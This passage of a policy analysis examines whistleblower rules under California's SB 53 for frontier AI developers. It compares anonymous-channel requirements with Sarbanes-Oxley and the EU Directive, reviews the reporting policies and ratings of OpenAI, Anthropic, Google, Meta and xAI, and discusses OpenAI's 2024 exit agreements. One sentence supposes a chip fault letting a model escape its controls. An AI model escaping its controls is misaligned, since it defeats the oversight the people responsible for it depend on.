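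Luskin points out that the Act requires anonymity in this channel but contains no explicit confidentiality rule for it. Anonymity means the company does not receive the employee's name, while confidentiality means anyone who learns the name must keep it secret. An employee needs confidentiality if they sign the report or if an investigator works out who they are.

SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report, as the Institute also notes. An employee could argue that a process is not a "reasonable" way to report anonymously if the company tries to identify the people who use it, but a court would have to accept that reading. If the company identifies and then punishes the employee, the ban on retaliation applies, provided the employee had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

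### How the content of a report can reveal its author

Removing the name from a report may not be enough to hide who wrote it. Suppose the developer has 4,000 employees, of whom 300 are covered. The anonymous report contains two facts: the test stopped after 60 tasks, and a draft of the public risk summary described the test as complete.

Only the nine people who ran the test or reviewed its results knew about the 60 tasks, and seven people commented on the draft summary. Three people belong to both groups. One of them is the manager accused in the report, which leaves the manager with only two colleagues to consider as possible authors. If only one of those two was in the room when the test stopped, and the investigator asks through the mailbox whether the author was there, a truthful answer will identify the author.

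If the employee had reported only the first fact, eight people besides the manager could have written the report. Citing a document that hundreds of employees can open would hide the employee's identity even better. But each detail that the employee leaves out makes the report harder to check. At the median organisation in the NAVEX data, investigators substantiated 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones. Missing detail may explain part of this gap, though people may also be more willing to sign a complaint when their evidence is strong.

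A company can unintentionally narrow down who filed an anonymous report. To confirm that the test stopped early, an investigator might check who opened the results file, and the access log would show only a handful of names. Restricting the channel to covered employees also reduces the number of possible reporters, in this example from 4,000 to 300 before anyone reads the report. The Institute concludes that companies can probably identify anonymous reporters, especially if other employees can't use the channel.

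### Two older models

Before SB 53, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already required some companies to take anonymous concerns from employees. Congress passed it in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, and it applies to the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee a listed company's accounts. According to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, the committee must establish procedures for the "receipt, retention, and treatment" of complaints about accounting and auditing, and for employees to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously.

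The federal securities regulator, the SEC, chose not to prescribe those procedures, reasoning that a method suited to a small company might not suit a multinational. It required companies to let the audit committee hire its own lawyers and other advisers at company expense. The committee can therefore investigate senior managers without asking them for money. SB 53 requires developers to send reports to directors every quarter but gives directors no such powers or budget.

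*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the EU Whistleblower Directive, is much more specific. It covers private organisations with 50 or more workers and reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety and data protection. The organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days and appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up diligently. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the person who made the report what action it has taken or plans to take, and why.

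| | SB 53 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a channel | Large frontier developers | Listed companies | Private organisations with 50 or more workers |
| Who can use it | Covered employees | Employees | Workers, and others if the organisation allows it |
| Anonymous reports | Company must accept them | Company must accept them | Each member state decides |
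| Who is in charge | Not specified | Audit committee | An impartial person or department |
| Acknowledgement | Not required | Not required | Within seven days |
| Feedback | Every month, on status and actions | Not required | Within three months, on actions and reasons |
| Secrecy of the reporter's identity | No express duty | Procedure must be confidential | Express duty, which includes indirect clues |

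The Directive would entitle an employee who reported on 10 June to an acknowledgement by 17 June and feedback by 17 September. SB 53 would not require an acknowledgement, but the employee should have had three updates by mid-September. The Californian schedule is faster and continues for as long as the case is open. The Directive sets only one feedback deadline, though some countries have added others. In Ireland, according to the law firm Bird & Bird, a reporter can ask in writing for further feedback every three months until the case closes.

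A developer can comply with SB 53 by telling the employee that it has closed the case and taken no action, whereas the Directive would require a European employer to explain why. In the preamble, the European Union describes such information as crucial for building trust and expects it to reduce unnecessary further reports and public disclosures. The Directive also allows outside lawyers to receive reports and, in smaller organisations, a legal officer to handle them, as long as the role is independent and free of conflicts of interest.

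The two laws also differ in how they protect identity. SB 53 guarantees that employees can report without giving their names, but it does not expressly require anyone who discovers a name to keep it secret. The European Union's Directive lets each country decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports. Its chapter *Provisions Applicable to Internal and External Reporting* allows only authorised staff to learn a reporter's identity without the reporter's explicit consent, with narrow exceptions for official investigations and court proceedings. The same rule covers any information from which someone could deduce the identity. In the invented case, it would restrict who could see the detail about the draft summary.

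### Whether internal hotlines work

The largest academic study of internal reporting, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Stubben and Welch, both accounting professors, obtained the records from NAVEX. The records ran from 2004 to 2017, according to Welch in Security Magazine.

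Stubben and Welch tested whether a large number of internal reports means that a company has more problems or that managers hear about problems in time to fix them. They found that companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Companies whose use of the reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The study found no evidence that more internal reports led to more reports to regulators. Companies with weaker governance used their systems less.

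These are correlations, and good management could explain both the busy hotline and the small number of lawsuits. Stubben and Welch reply that if the severity of a company's problems drove both numbers, companies with more reports should face more lawsuits, and they found the reverse. That makes severity a less likely explanation but does not rule out good management. Every company in the study already had a hotline, so the study compares heavily used systems with neglected ones and cannot show what happens when a company installs its first. The researchers also could not read the text of the reports.

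It is easier to test whether a hotline works at all. In the field test, Soltes sent each company four invented concerns, about accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. The published version, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), reported that one-fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, a web link to the wrong page or an email address that rejected messages. About 10% did not respond in time. The earlier version found that 13% of the companies explicitly discouraged anonymity, and that companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so. The sample came from large and medium-sized listed companies, which Soltes expected to have better hotlines than small ones.

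These companies were already subject to Sarbanes-Oxley. Soltes partly blames how that law works, because regulators gave little guidance on hotline design and historically did not check whether hotlines worked, and auditors did not regard checking as their job. SB 53 has the same weakness because it does not require anyone to test the channels, though a state official could repeat Soltes's test at each large developer in an afternoon.

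A prompt reply does not guarantee a proper investigation, and Soltes could not observe whether one followed. According to an article by ADT's forensic audit manager, which Soltes quotes, the security company's ethics hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, and nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to a single scheme that cost the company more than $100,000. Investigating the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

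Whether a hotline should be external or internal is less settled than company practice suggests. The Journal of Accountancy calls third-party administration a widely accepted best practice, but reports research in which some ways of running fraud hotlines made employees less willing to use them. Soltes also cites a 1999 study that advised companies to keep reporting and investigation in-house.

Employees who go to a regulator have usually tried their employer first. Soltes cites 2018 SEC figures in which 83% of people who reported to the agency's whistleblower programme had already raised the matter internally. This gives less reason to fear that employees will bypass a company channel when the law lets them go straight to the state. It does not show that most internal reports fail, since people whose employers fixed the problem had little reason to contact the SEC.

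It is uncertain how far any of this applies to frontier developers. More than half of the reports in Stubben and Welch's data concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8.1% concerned workplace safety, and 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which Congress required the hotlines. The median organisation in the NAVEX data received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. At that rate, 300 covered employees would send about five reports a year on all subjects, and perhaps one or none about catastrophic risk. An excellent channel could therefore receive no reports for a year, and the developer's directors would have trouble distinguishing it from one that employees are afraid to use.

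## What the developers have put in place

SB 53 does not require a large frontier developer to publish the rules of its anonymous channel, so outsiders know only what each company has put on its website or told researchers. By June 2026, OpenAI had published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic had published one of its two policies. Google, Meta and xAI had kept theirs private, although Google and Meta describe some of their reporting routes in public codes of conduct. A company that keeps its policy private may still run a good channel.

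All five companies had some kind of whistleblowing policy before the Act took effect. OpenAI's additions since then are the easiest to see.

### OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) says it opened a 24-hour anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. That October, it became the first frontier developer to publish its reporting policy. In the three-page document, OpenAI (2024) told staff that they had a responsibility to report suspected misconduct. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the policy in December 2025 for lacking detail and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

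On 12 January 2026, eleven days after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI replaced this document with a 13-page version. Under the new Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), employees, interns, the "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to the company can submit reports. This group is much wider than the Act's covered employees. A freelance red-teamer, for example, could use the Integrity Line but might have no claim under section 1107.1 if OpenAI then ended the contract. OpenAI does ask outside workers to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

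People can contact OpenAI's Integrity Line by voice or in writing without giving their name. The Compliance team runs the line and can use it to ask anonymous reporters questions. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify the sender. Without that metadata, the company can't trace the connection, but it could still work out who wrote a report from its contents.

OpenAI divides reports into two categories and makes different promises about each. "Misconduct" means a breach of law or company policy, or a workplace health and safety risk. The company aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. It promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances, and tells the reporter when it has resolved the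 matter. In some cases, including retaliation, it may check in with the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

OpenAI defines an "AI Safety Concern" as a good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may then conclude that they did, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review ends, but sets no deadline and promises no updates before then.

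The difference matters for the shortened biological weapons test in the earlier example, because the employee's report could fit either category. OpenAI gives noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks, as an example of an AI safety concern. It also lists breaches of AI safety law as misconduct, and SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

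Suppose the employee reports the test to OpenAI on 10 June. If Compliance treats the report as misconduct, the employee should receive an acknowledgement by 12 June and an update by 10 July, when SB 53 also requires the first update. If Compliance treats it as an AI safety concern, OpenAI's policy sets no date for either. The Act requires monthly updates in both cases, and OpenAI may well send them, but an employee who relied on the policy would not know to expect them.

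OpenAI also defines "good faith" more strictly than its ordinary meaning. The reporter must reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The new safety team member who passes on an unchecked rumour may use the channel under SB 53, but might not meet OpenAI's definition. However, a belief that a problem needs more attention is easier to justify than a belief that it could kill or injure more than 50 people. OpenAI also expressly calls a report bad faith only if the person knows it is false or misleading.

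OpenAI's policy gives directors a role only in some cases. The company may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct and may escalate a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee. The policy does not mention the quarterly reports to officers and directors that the Act requires.

OpenAI's policy on outside reporting is more generous than the Act. It tells personnel that they can go to an authority without notifying the company first, and it lists the California Attorney General's hotline for reporting breaches of SB 53 or potentially catastrophic safety issues. It also names Congress, which the Act may not cover. The same policy treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. In an appendix for the European Union, OpenAI explains when the law there may protect public disclosure. It also promises not to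 reveal a reporter's identity, or clues to it, to anyone other than authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. Staff in California get a looser promise that the company will share information only with people who need to know it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic employees can raise AI safety concerns through an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is the company's voluntary policy on managing extreme risks from its models. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy but planned to share more soon.

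Anthropic published its rules for RSP reports the following month. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes how they worked. AIWI is a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies and campaigns for the companies to publish their policies. Under these rules, anonymous reports went through a system supplied by NAVEX, a hotline company, to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time. Reports about the officer's conduct went to the company's President.

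Under this arrangement, reports go to an officer who understands the RSP but may have taken part in the decision that an employee is questioning. The exception for the officer's own conduct helps only if the reporter, or whoever first opens the report, recognises the conflict. A report that criticises both the officer and the President would need to go elsewhere, perhaps to the board.

Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but AIWI thought it also covered research partners and evaluation organisations. If so, outside evaluators can report concerns to Anthropic through a channel that SB 53 does not require. AIWI was still trying to clarify how far the coverage extended.

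Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy about two weeks before SB 53 took effect and five months into AIWI's campaign. That timing casts doubt on AIWI's statement that Anthropic was the first AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. However, the Act required Anthropic only to have a reporting channel, so publishing the policy went beyond the law's requirements.

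Anthropic revised the policy in early 2026. In a Future of Life Institute survey, the company said it had released the revision internally in February, expanding the reporting channels and letting employees ask informally whether something might breach the RSP. This helps employees who have noticed a problem but are not ready to accuse anyone. The revision also aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP. The institute's scoring sheet cites a version dated 24 March, so Anthropic may have revised the policy again.

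The published policy covers breaches of the RSP, but Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The company explained this in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), where it also said that the RSP would remain voluntary and might exceed or differ from legal requirements.

An employee might therefore find a breach of the compliance framework that does not breach the RSP. Anthropic's second whistleblowing policy, which is internal and unpublished, should cover such a report because it applies to violations of law, company policy and the company's standards. It may be the more important policy for reports about SB 53 itself. A breach of the RSP alone would not violate SB 53 unless it also made one of the company's public statements false or misleading. Many breaches would probably violate both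 the framework and the RSP, because the framework grew out of the same practices as the RSP.

### Google, Meta and xAI

According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index, Google has no public whistleblowing policy. Its code of conduct lists several ways to raise a concern, forbids retaliation, and applies to employees and the extended workforce. Google gave the institute more detail about its internal policy in a late 2025 survey. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that Google's transparency about this policy was an example of how companies had improved. In 2026, however, the institute gave Google only 2 points out of 10 for how easily the people covered by the policy could find it.

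When the institute repeated its survey in 2026, Google reported no changes to its whistleblowing policy since the previous survey, although SB 53 had taken effect in between. Google's existing system may already have met the Act's requirements, or the company may have created a separate channel that it did not count as part of the policy. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already required it to accept anonymous concerns about accounting. A company with such a hotline could open it to reports about catastrophic risk, but would still have to add the monthly updates.

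Meta also has an internal Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which is available to its personnel. The company told the Future of Life Institute that its Compliance and Legal department oversees whistleblowing and that it was developing further procedures for AI risks. These would cover breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and, in SB 53's words, any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. Employees would be able to report anonymously. All reports would eventually reach an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

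The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five months after the duty to have a channel took effect. If Meta was by then a large frontier developer, as seems very probable, it already needed a working channel. Its existing integrity line might have met that duty in the meantime, so the unfinished procedures do not prove a breach. The planned list of recipients is a separate concern, because an employee who wants to report a decision by the Chief AI Officer would need to know that the report could go to someone else first. Meta's description includes no such alternative and does not mention the board.

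Less is known about xAI. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in late 2025 that it had a non-public whistleblowing policy, but it did not answer the 2026 survey. The company has said that its employees are protected when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. SB 53 does not require a danger to be imminent, so employees who rely on that statement could underestimate their legal rights.

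The Future of Life Institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which could affect who is entitled to use an anonymous channel there. If "covered employees" means only members of a safety team, a company with a tiny team would have very few of them and could easily guess who sent an anonymous report. The broader reading, which includes people who protect model weights, would avoid this problem.

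The index does not grade Microsoft, Amazon or NVIDIA, whose status under SB 53 is uncertain. The institute does cite Microsoft, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as an example of a large company that is very open about its internal whistleblowing system.

### The five companies compared

The entries for Google, Meta and xAI are based on evidence the Future of Life Institute collected up to June 2026. "None found" means the institute gave the company no credit on that point.

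| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Only for breaches of the RSP | No, but public code of conduct | No, but summary in code of conduct | No |
| Who may use it | All personnel and service providers | Employees and directors, apparently also research partners | Employees and extended workforce | Meta personnel | Unclear |
| Anonymous reporting | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, through a NAVEX system | No two-way system found | Planned for AI risks | No two-way system found |
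| Monthly updates | One update within 30 days for misconduct, none promised for AI safety concerns | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Who handles reports | Compliance and other investigation teams | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the President if the report concerns the officer | Unclear | Compliance and Legal, with AI reports also going to two AI executives | A designated role, not named in the index |
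| Reports to the board | In some serious cases | Unclear | Separate channel for reports about executives, but regular reports unclear | None found | None found |
| Outside recipients | Yes, including the California Attorney General | Yes | Yes | Yes | Government agencies, for imminent threats |
| Latest known change | 12 January 2026 | February or March 2026 | None reported since late 2025 | AI procedures under development in 2026 | Unclear |

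None of the five developers is known to promise monthly updates throughout an investigation, although these updates are among the Act's most specific requirements. Employees have a legal right to the updates whether or not company policy mentions them. If a policy omits them, this matters mainly because employees may not know to ask.

### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute assesses AI companies' whistleblowing policies against 29 criteria in five groups. It took most of the criteria from the EU Whistleblower Directive, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the ISO 37002 standard for whistleblowing systems, and added several about AI. It scores each criterion from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The overall score is the average of the five group scores.

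| Score out of 10 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Management and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall, summer 2026 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Overall, winter 2025 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

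Four of the five scores rose after SB 53 took effect, but this is weak evidence that the law improved the policies. The Future of Life Institute gives no points where it has no information, so a company can raise its score by disclosing more about an unchanged policy. Meta, whose score more than doubled, answered the institute's survey in 2026. Fortune had reported in December 2025 that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not answer. Meta's score for the range of people it protects rose from 2 (Future of Life Institute, 2025) to 10. Anthropic's score for accessibility rose from 0 to 10 after it published its RSP reporting policy.

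The scores for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are too close to support a ranking. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes a hotline that lets the company communicate with people who report anonymously. Full marks on that item would have raised OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's. Google's score depends heavily on the company's own description of a policy that outsiders cannot read.

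The lowest scores are for management and quality checks. No company received points for measuring how well its system works, for rules on keeping and deleting records, or for independent certification. Only Meta received points for training. The institute looked for at least 12 months of monitoring for retaliation after an investigation closes, and gave every company zero. OpenAI checks only once, after 30 to 45 days, so a manager who wanted to punish someone could wait for the next performance review.

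A panel of seven experts separately graded each company's governance and accountability, taking into account its corporate structure and record with employees who raised concerns. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Google's policy scored slightly higher than OpenAI's, but its overall governance grade was lower. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, and the published average does not show how much of the gap was due to Google's record with employees.

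AIWI had assessed the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy using Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU Directive, with help from legal and governance specialists, and made 13 recommendations. Its preliminary assessment of the new version, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical: a central role for Compliance, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and timetables for communicating with reporters. OpenAI replied that it had already been revising the policy when AIWI sent its findings, so the changes cannot all be credited to AIWI. Only the references to the Act and the Attorney General's hotline can be traced to SB 53 with confidence.

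AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company, though only one other company had published one. It also found that the policy contained no commitment to four things that AIWI regarded as requirements of SB 53:

- monthly updates during an investigation
- quarterly reports to officers and directors
- an annual notice of employees' rights
- a separate procedure for reports about senior leaders

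The first two are clear duties, but the Act does not require a company to write them into its policy, and AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might carry them out anyway. An annual notice is only one of the Act's options, and OpenAI could give it separately from the policy. The fourth item goes further than the Act's exception for accused officers and directors. In its index, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for reports about executives. The two groups may have used different evidence, because OpenAI also answered the institute's survey.

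AIWI may have been too generous in praising OpenAI's promise to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It did not note that OpenAI makes this promise only for reports of misconduct. SB 53 protects a researcher who reports a dangerous model that breaks no law, but that report would probably fall into OpenAI's other category, for which the company promises no timetable.

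AIWI also inferred that OpenAI may regard all its employees as covered employees, because the policy does not restrict who can use the anonymous channel. This reads too much into the policy, since a company can let anyone use its hotline and still argue in court that a particular engineer was not covered. The Integrity Line was open to employees generally in 2024, before SB 53 existed, and OpenAI also accepts reports from suppliers, who cannot be covered employees.

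### Evidence of use

A written policy shows what a company has told employees it will do, but not whether they use the channel, whether investigators find out what happened, or whether managers retaliate against people who report. AIWI therefore wants companies to regularly publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often retaliation follows, and how satisfied the people who reported are.

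No frontier developer in the index is known to publish whistleblowing statistics regularly, though the Future of Life Institute notes that large companies in other industries do so every year. Anthropic has come closest. According to AIWI, it informally shared information about the use of its channel with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, during a review of the RSP, but AIWI gives no numbers. Anthropic has also committed to checking compliance with its reporting policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews, though AIWI had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

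Developers have one good reason to be cautious about publishing figures on internal reports, since their channels may receive very few. If a company announced that it had received one anonymous report about biological weapons testing, colleagues might guess who wrote it. The company could avoid this by publishing a single total for all subjects, along with the share that were anonymous and the average time to close a case.

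A staff survey would help show whether a low number of reports reflects few problems or little trust in the channel. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and that there should be no credible cases of retaliation in the past two years. On its campaign page, AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. If that is still true at companies covered by SB 53, their notices to employees are not working.

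A company's promises may also not be legally binding. AIWI warns that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly, and that American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss employees at any time. Covered employees can still rely on SB 53, but contractors may have no way to enforce the protection OpenAI promises them in its policy, because SB 53 does not provide it.

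For this reason, AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before making a serious report inside their company. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure is a share of cases, not the rate at which people who report internally suffer retaliation. Most whistleblowers go to their employer first, so internal whistleblowers would make up most of the cases even if reporting internally were no more dangerous than going to a regulator. Employers are also more likely to know about an internal report, and they cannot retaliate over a report they don't know about. An anonymous channel is meant to reduce this risk by keeping the reporter's name from the employer, but without figures on retaliation, employees at frontier developers cannot tell how often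 it works.

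## Nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements

An employee who wants to take a concern outside the company may have signed a contract that forbids it. A nondisclosure agreement prohibits revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement prohibits criticizing the company, even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential. SB 53 limits both kinds of contract, but only where they would prevent a report that the law protects.

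### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox described the exit agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to accept. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, the agreement banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed.

OpenAI paid employees partly in profit units, a form of equity that vested (became theirs) over time. The letter they received on leaving, which Hasnain quotes from Vox, required them "to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. The release included the ban on criticism, and anyone who refused to sign it or later broke the ban could lose equity probably worth millions of dollars.

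The employment contract had mentioned a general release but not a ban on criticism. A forum post, *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, argued that the ban was therefore unenforceable, because a company generally cannot add a term to an agreement without giving something in return. This was an informed guess, made without seeing the contracts or researching California law, and no employee with millions of dollars at stake could safely have relied on it.

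OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

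Vox then published documents that cast doubt on these accounts. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023, and Gizmodo reported that papers signed by Altman and other executives put former employees' equity at risk. The executives may have signed without reading every term, but their signatures make it harder to excuse not knowing what the documents said.

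OpenAI withdrew much of this on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company told former employees it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also promised to remove the language from its exit paperwork and released former employees from their non-disparagement terms, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". People whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them therefore remained under the ban. The announcement did not lift anyone's duty of confidentiality.

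Outsiders could not easily check how many people OpenAI had released. The post *OpenAI fallout* voiced a suspicion that some prominent safety researchers had not received the message, and pointed out that anyone still under the agreement could not say so.

### The complaint to the SEC

The next allegations concerned contact with the government. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. The whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

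The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to regulators, according to Legal Dive. They also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to the government and had to give up any whistleblower award. The SEC pays these awards to people whose information leads to a large enough penalty. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that the whistleblowers wanted the agency to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement.

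The SEC had punished other companies for similar terms. Legal Dive cites a $10 million fine for the investment firm D.E. Shaw, whose confidentiality terms had no exception for SEC whistleblowers, and a $225,000 fine for Monolith Resources, which had made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. The lawyers also cited the contractor KBR, which the SEC sanctioned even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording. On that precedent, OpenAI's changes in May would not have excused its earlier agreements.

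In August 2024, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, asked Altman for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. The SEC does not normally disclose its investigations, and no penalty against OpenAI over these agreements is publicly known.

### What section 1107.1 bars

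Under section 1107.1(a), a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The ban applies to any contract with that effect, whatever its title. A company can keep a general nondisclosure agreement, but it cannot use that agreement or a non-disparagement clause against a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General.

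The law also covers contracts to which the employee is not a party. Suppose a developer promises a chip supplier that its staff will never reveal faults in the supplier's hardware to anyone. If one of those faults lets a model escape its controls, the developer cannot rely on that promise to stop a protected report.

Section 1107.1(b) forbids a developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. The ban therefore also covers reports about laws other than SB 53 and reports made to other recipients. For example, a new contract could not stop a member of the safety team from reporting unpaid overtime to the state's labour inspectors. Section 1107.1(b) does not give a recruiter this protection, although section 1102.5 still applies to them.

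The Act does not define "prevents". A clause that requires the company's consent to report plainly qualifies, since the company can refuse. It is less clear whether a clause qualifies if it only requires the employee to notify the company first, because the employee can still report, though not anonymously. A clause that makes the employee give up an award for reporting removes a reason to report without forbidding it. Courts could read the word broadly because the California Legislature directed them to construe the Act liberally.

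The Act does not require developers to specify which disclosures an agreement cannot prohibit. A developer can write that nothing in the agreement prohibits disclosures protected by law. That wording probably keeps the agreement lawful, but employees still have to find out which disclosures the law protects.

The Act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. If a defence contract limits certain test results to people with a security clearance, SB 53 might not protect a researcher who sends them to the state Attorney General. Reporting to a federal official with the right clearance would be safer.

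### Agreements signed before 2026

Labor Code provisions apply retroactively only if they say so, and SB 53 contains no such statement. A developer therefore did not breach section 1107.1 by signing a restrictive contract in 2023. But enforcing that contract after 1 January 2026 is a new act, and section 1107.1(a) forbids it. A lawsuit, and probably a letter threatening one, would count as enforcement. Alston & Bird (2025) and The National Law Review both mention enforcement in their summaries of the ban.

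Section 1107.1(b) omits the word "enforce", which section 1107.1(a) uses, so its wording covers only new contracts. A developer could argue that the Legislature left the word out deliberately. If a covered employee who signed a contract in 2023 wants to report a breach of SB 53 to the Office of Emergency Services, section 1107.1(a) does not list that office as a recipient, and section 1107.1(b) does not apply to the old contract.

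The employee would have good grounds to reply that Section 1102.5 already forbids an employer to enforce a rule or policy that stops such reports, and that a standard contract every employee signs looks much like a policy. The employee could also rely on California's Civil Code, which provides that a private agreement cannot override a law established for a public reason. The omission may therefore matter little in court, though it makes the employee's position harder to explain in advance.

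A developer can probably also leave an old clause in a signed agreement without violating section 1107.1. The Act does not require companies to withdraw such clauses or tell the people who signed them which parts no longer apply. Covered employees should at least receive the general notice of their rights, but former employees are not entitled to it.

### Former employees

The Act's definition of a covered employee, someone "responsible for" certain risks, does not mention former employees. How much this matters depends on when the person reports. Suppose an alignment researcher resigns on 30 June 2026:

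- If the researcher went to the Attorney General in May and the company sues in July, the Act should apply, because the researcher was a covered employee when making the report.
- If the researcher goes to the Attorney General in August, the company can argue that the report came from someone the Act does not cover.
- If the researcher signed an exit agreement on the last day of work that forbids later reports, the company entered into it with a covered employee, but the ban takes effect only after the researcher stops being one.

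A court could still protect the researcher in the last two cases. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), the US Supreme Court read "employees" in a federal discrimination law to include former employees, partly because employers could otherwise punish people after they left. A developer would reply that "responsible for" describes a current job. It could add that the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act expressly includes former employees, so legislators know how to include them.

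SB 53 is weakest on exit agreements, the kind of contract that caused the 2024 scandal at OpenAI. The most notorious term in OpenAI's agreements prohibited public criticism of the company. Even if SB 53 covers former employees, it would not have banned that term, because it does not protect public criticism.

### How one clause applies to five recipients

A covered employee signed an invented contract in 2024 that contains these terms:

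> The Employee shall not disclose Confidential Information, including information about the testing and safety of unreleased models, to any third party without the Company's prior written consent. The Employee shall not disparage the Company. These obligations continue after employment ends.

The employee still works for the company, a large frontier developer, and has reasonable cause to report the shortened biological weapons test from the earlier example.

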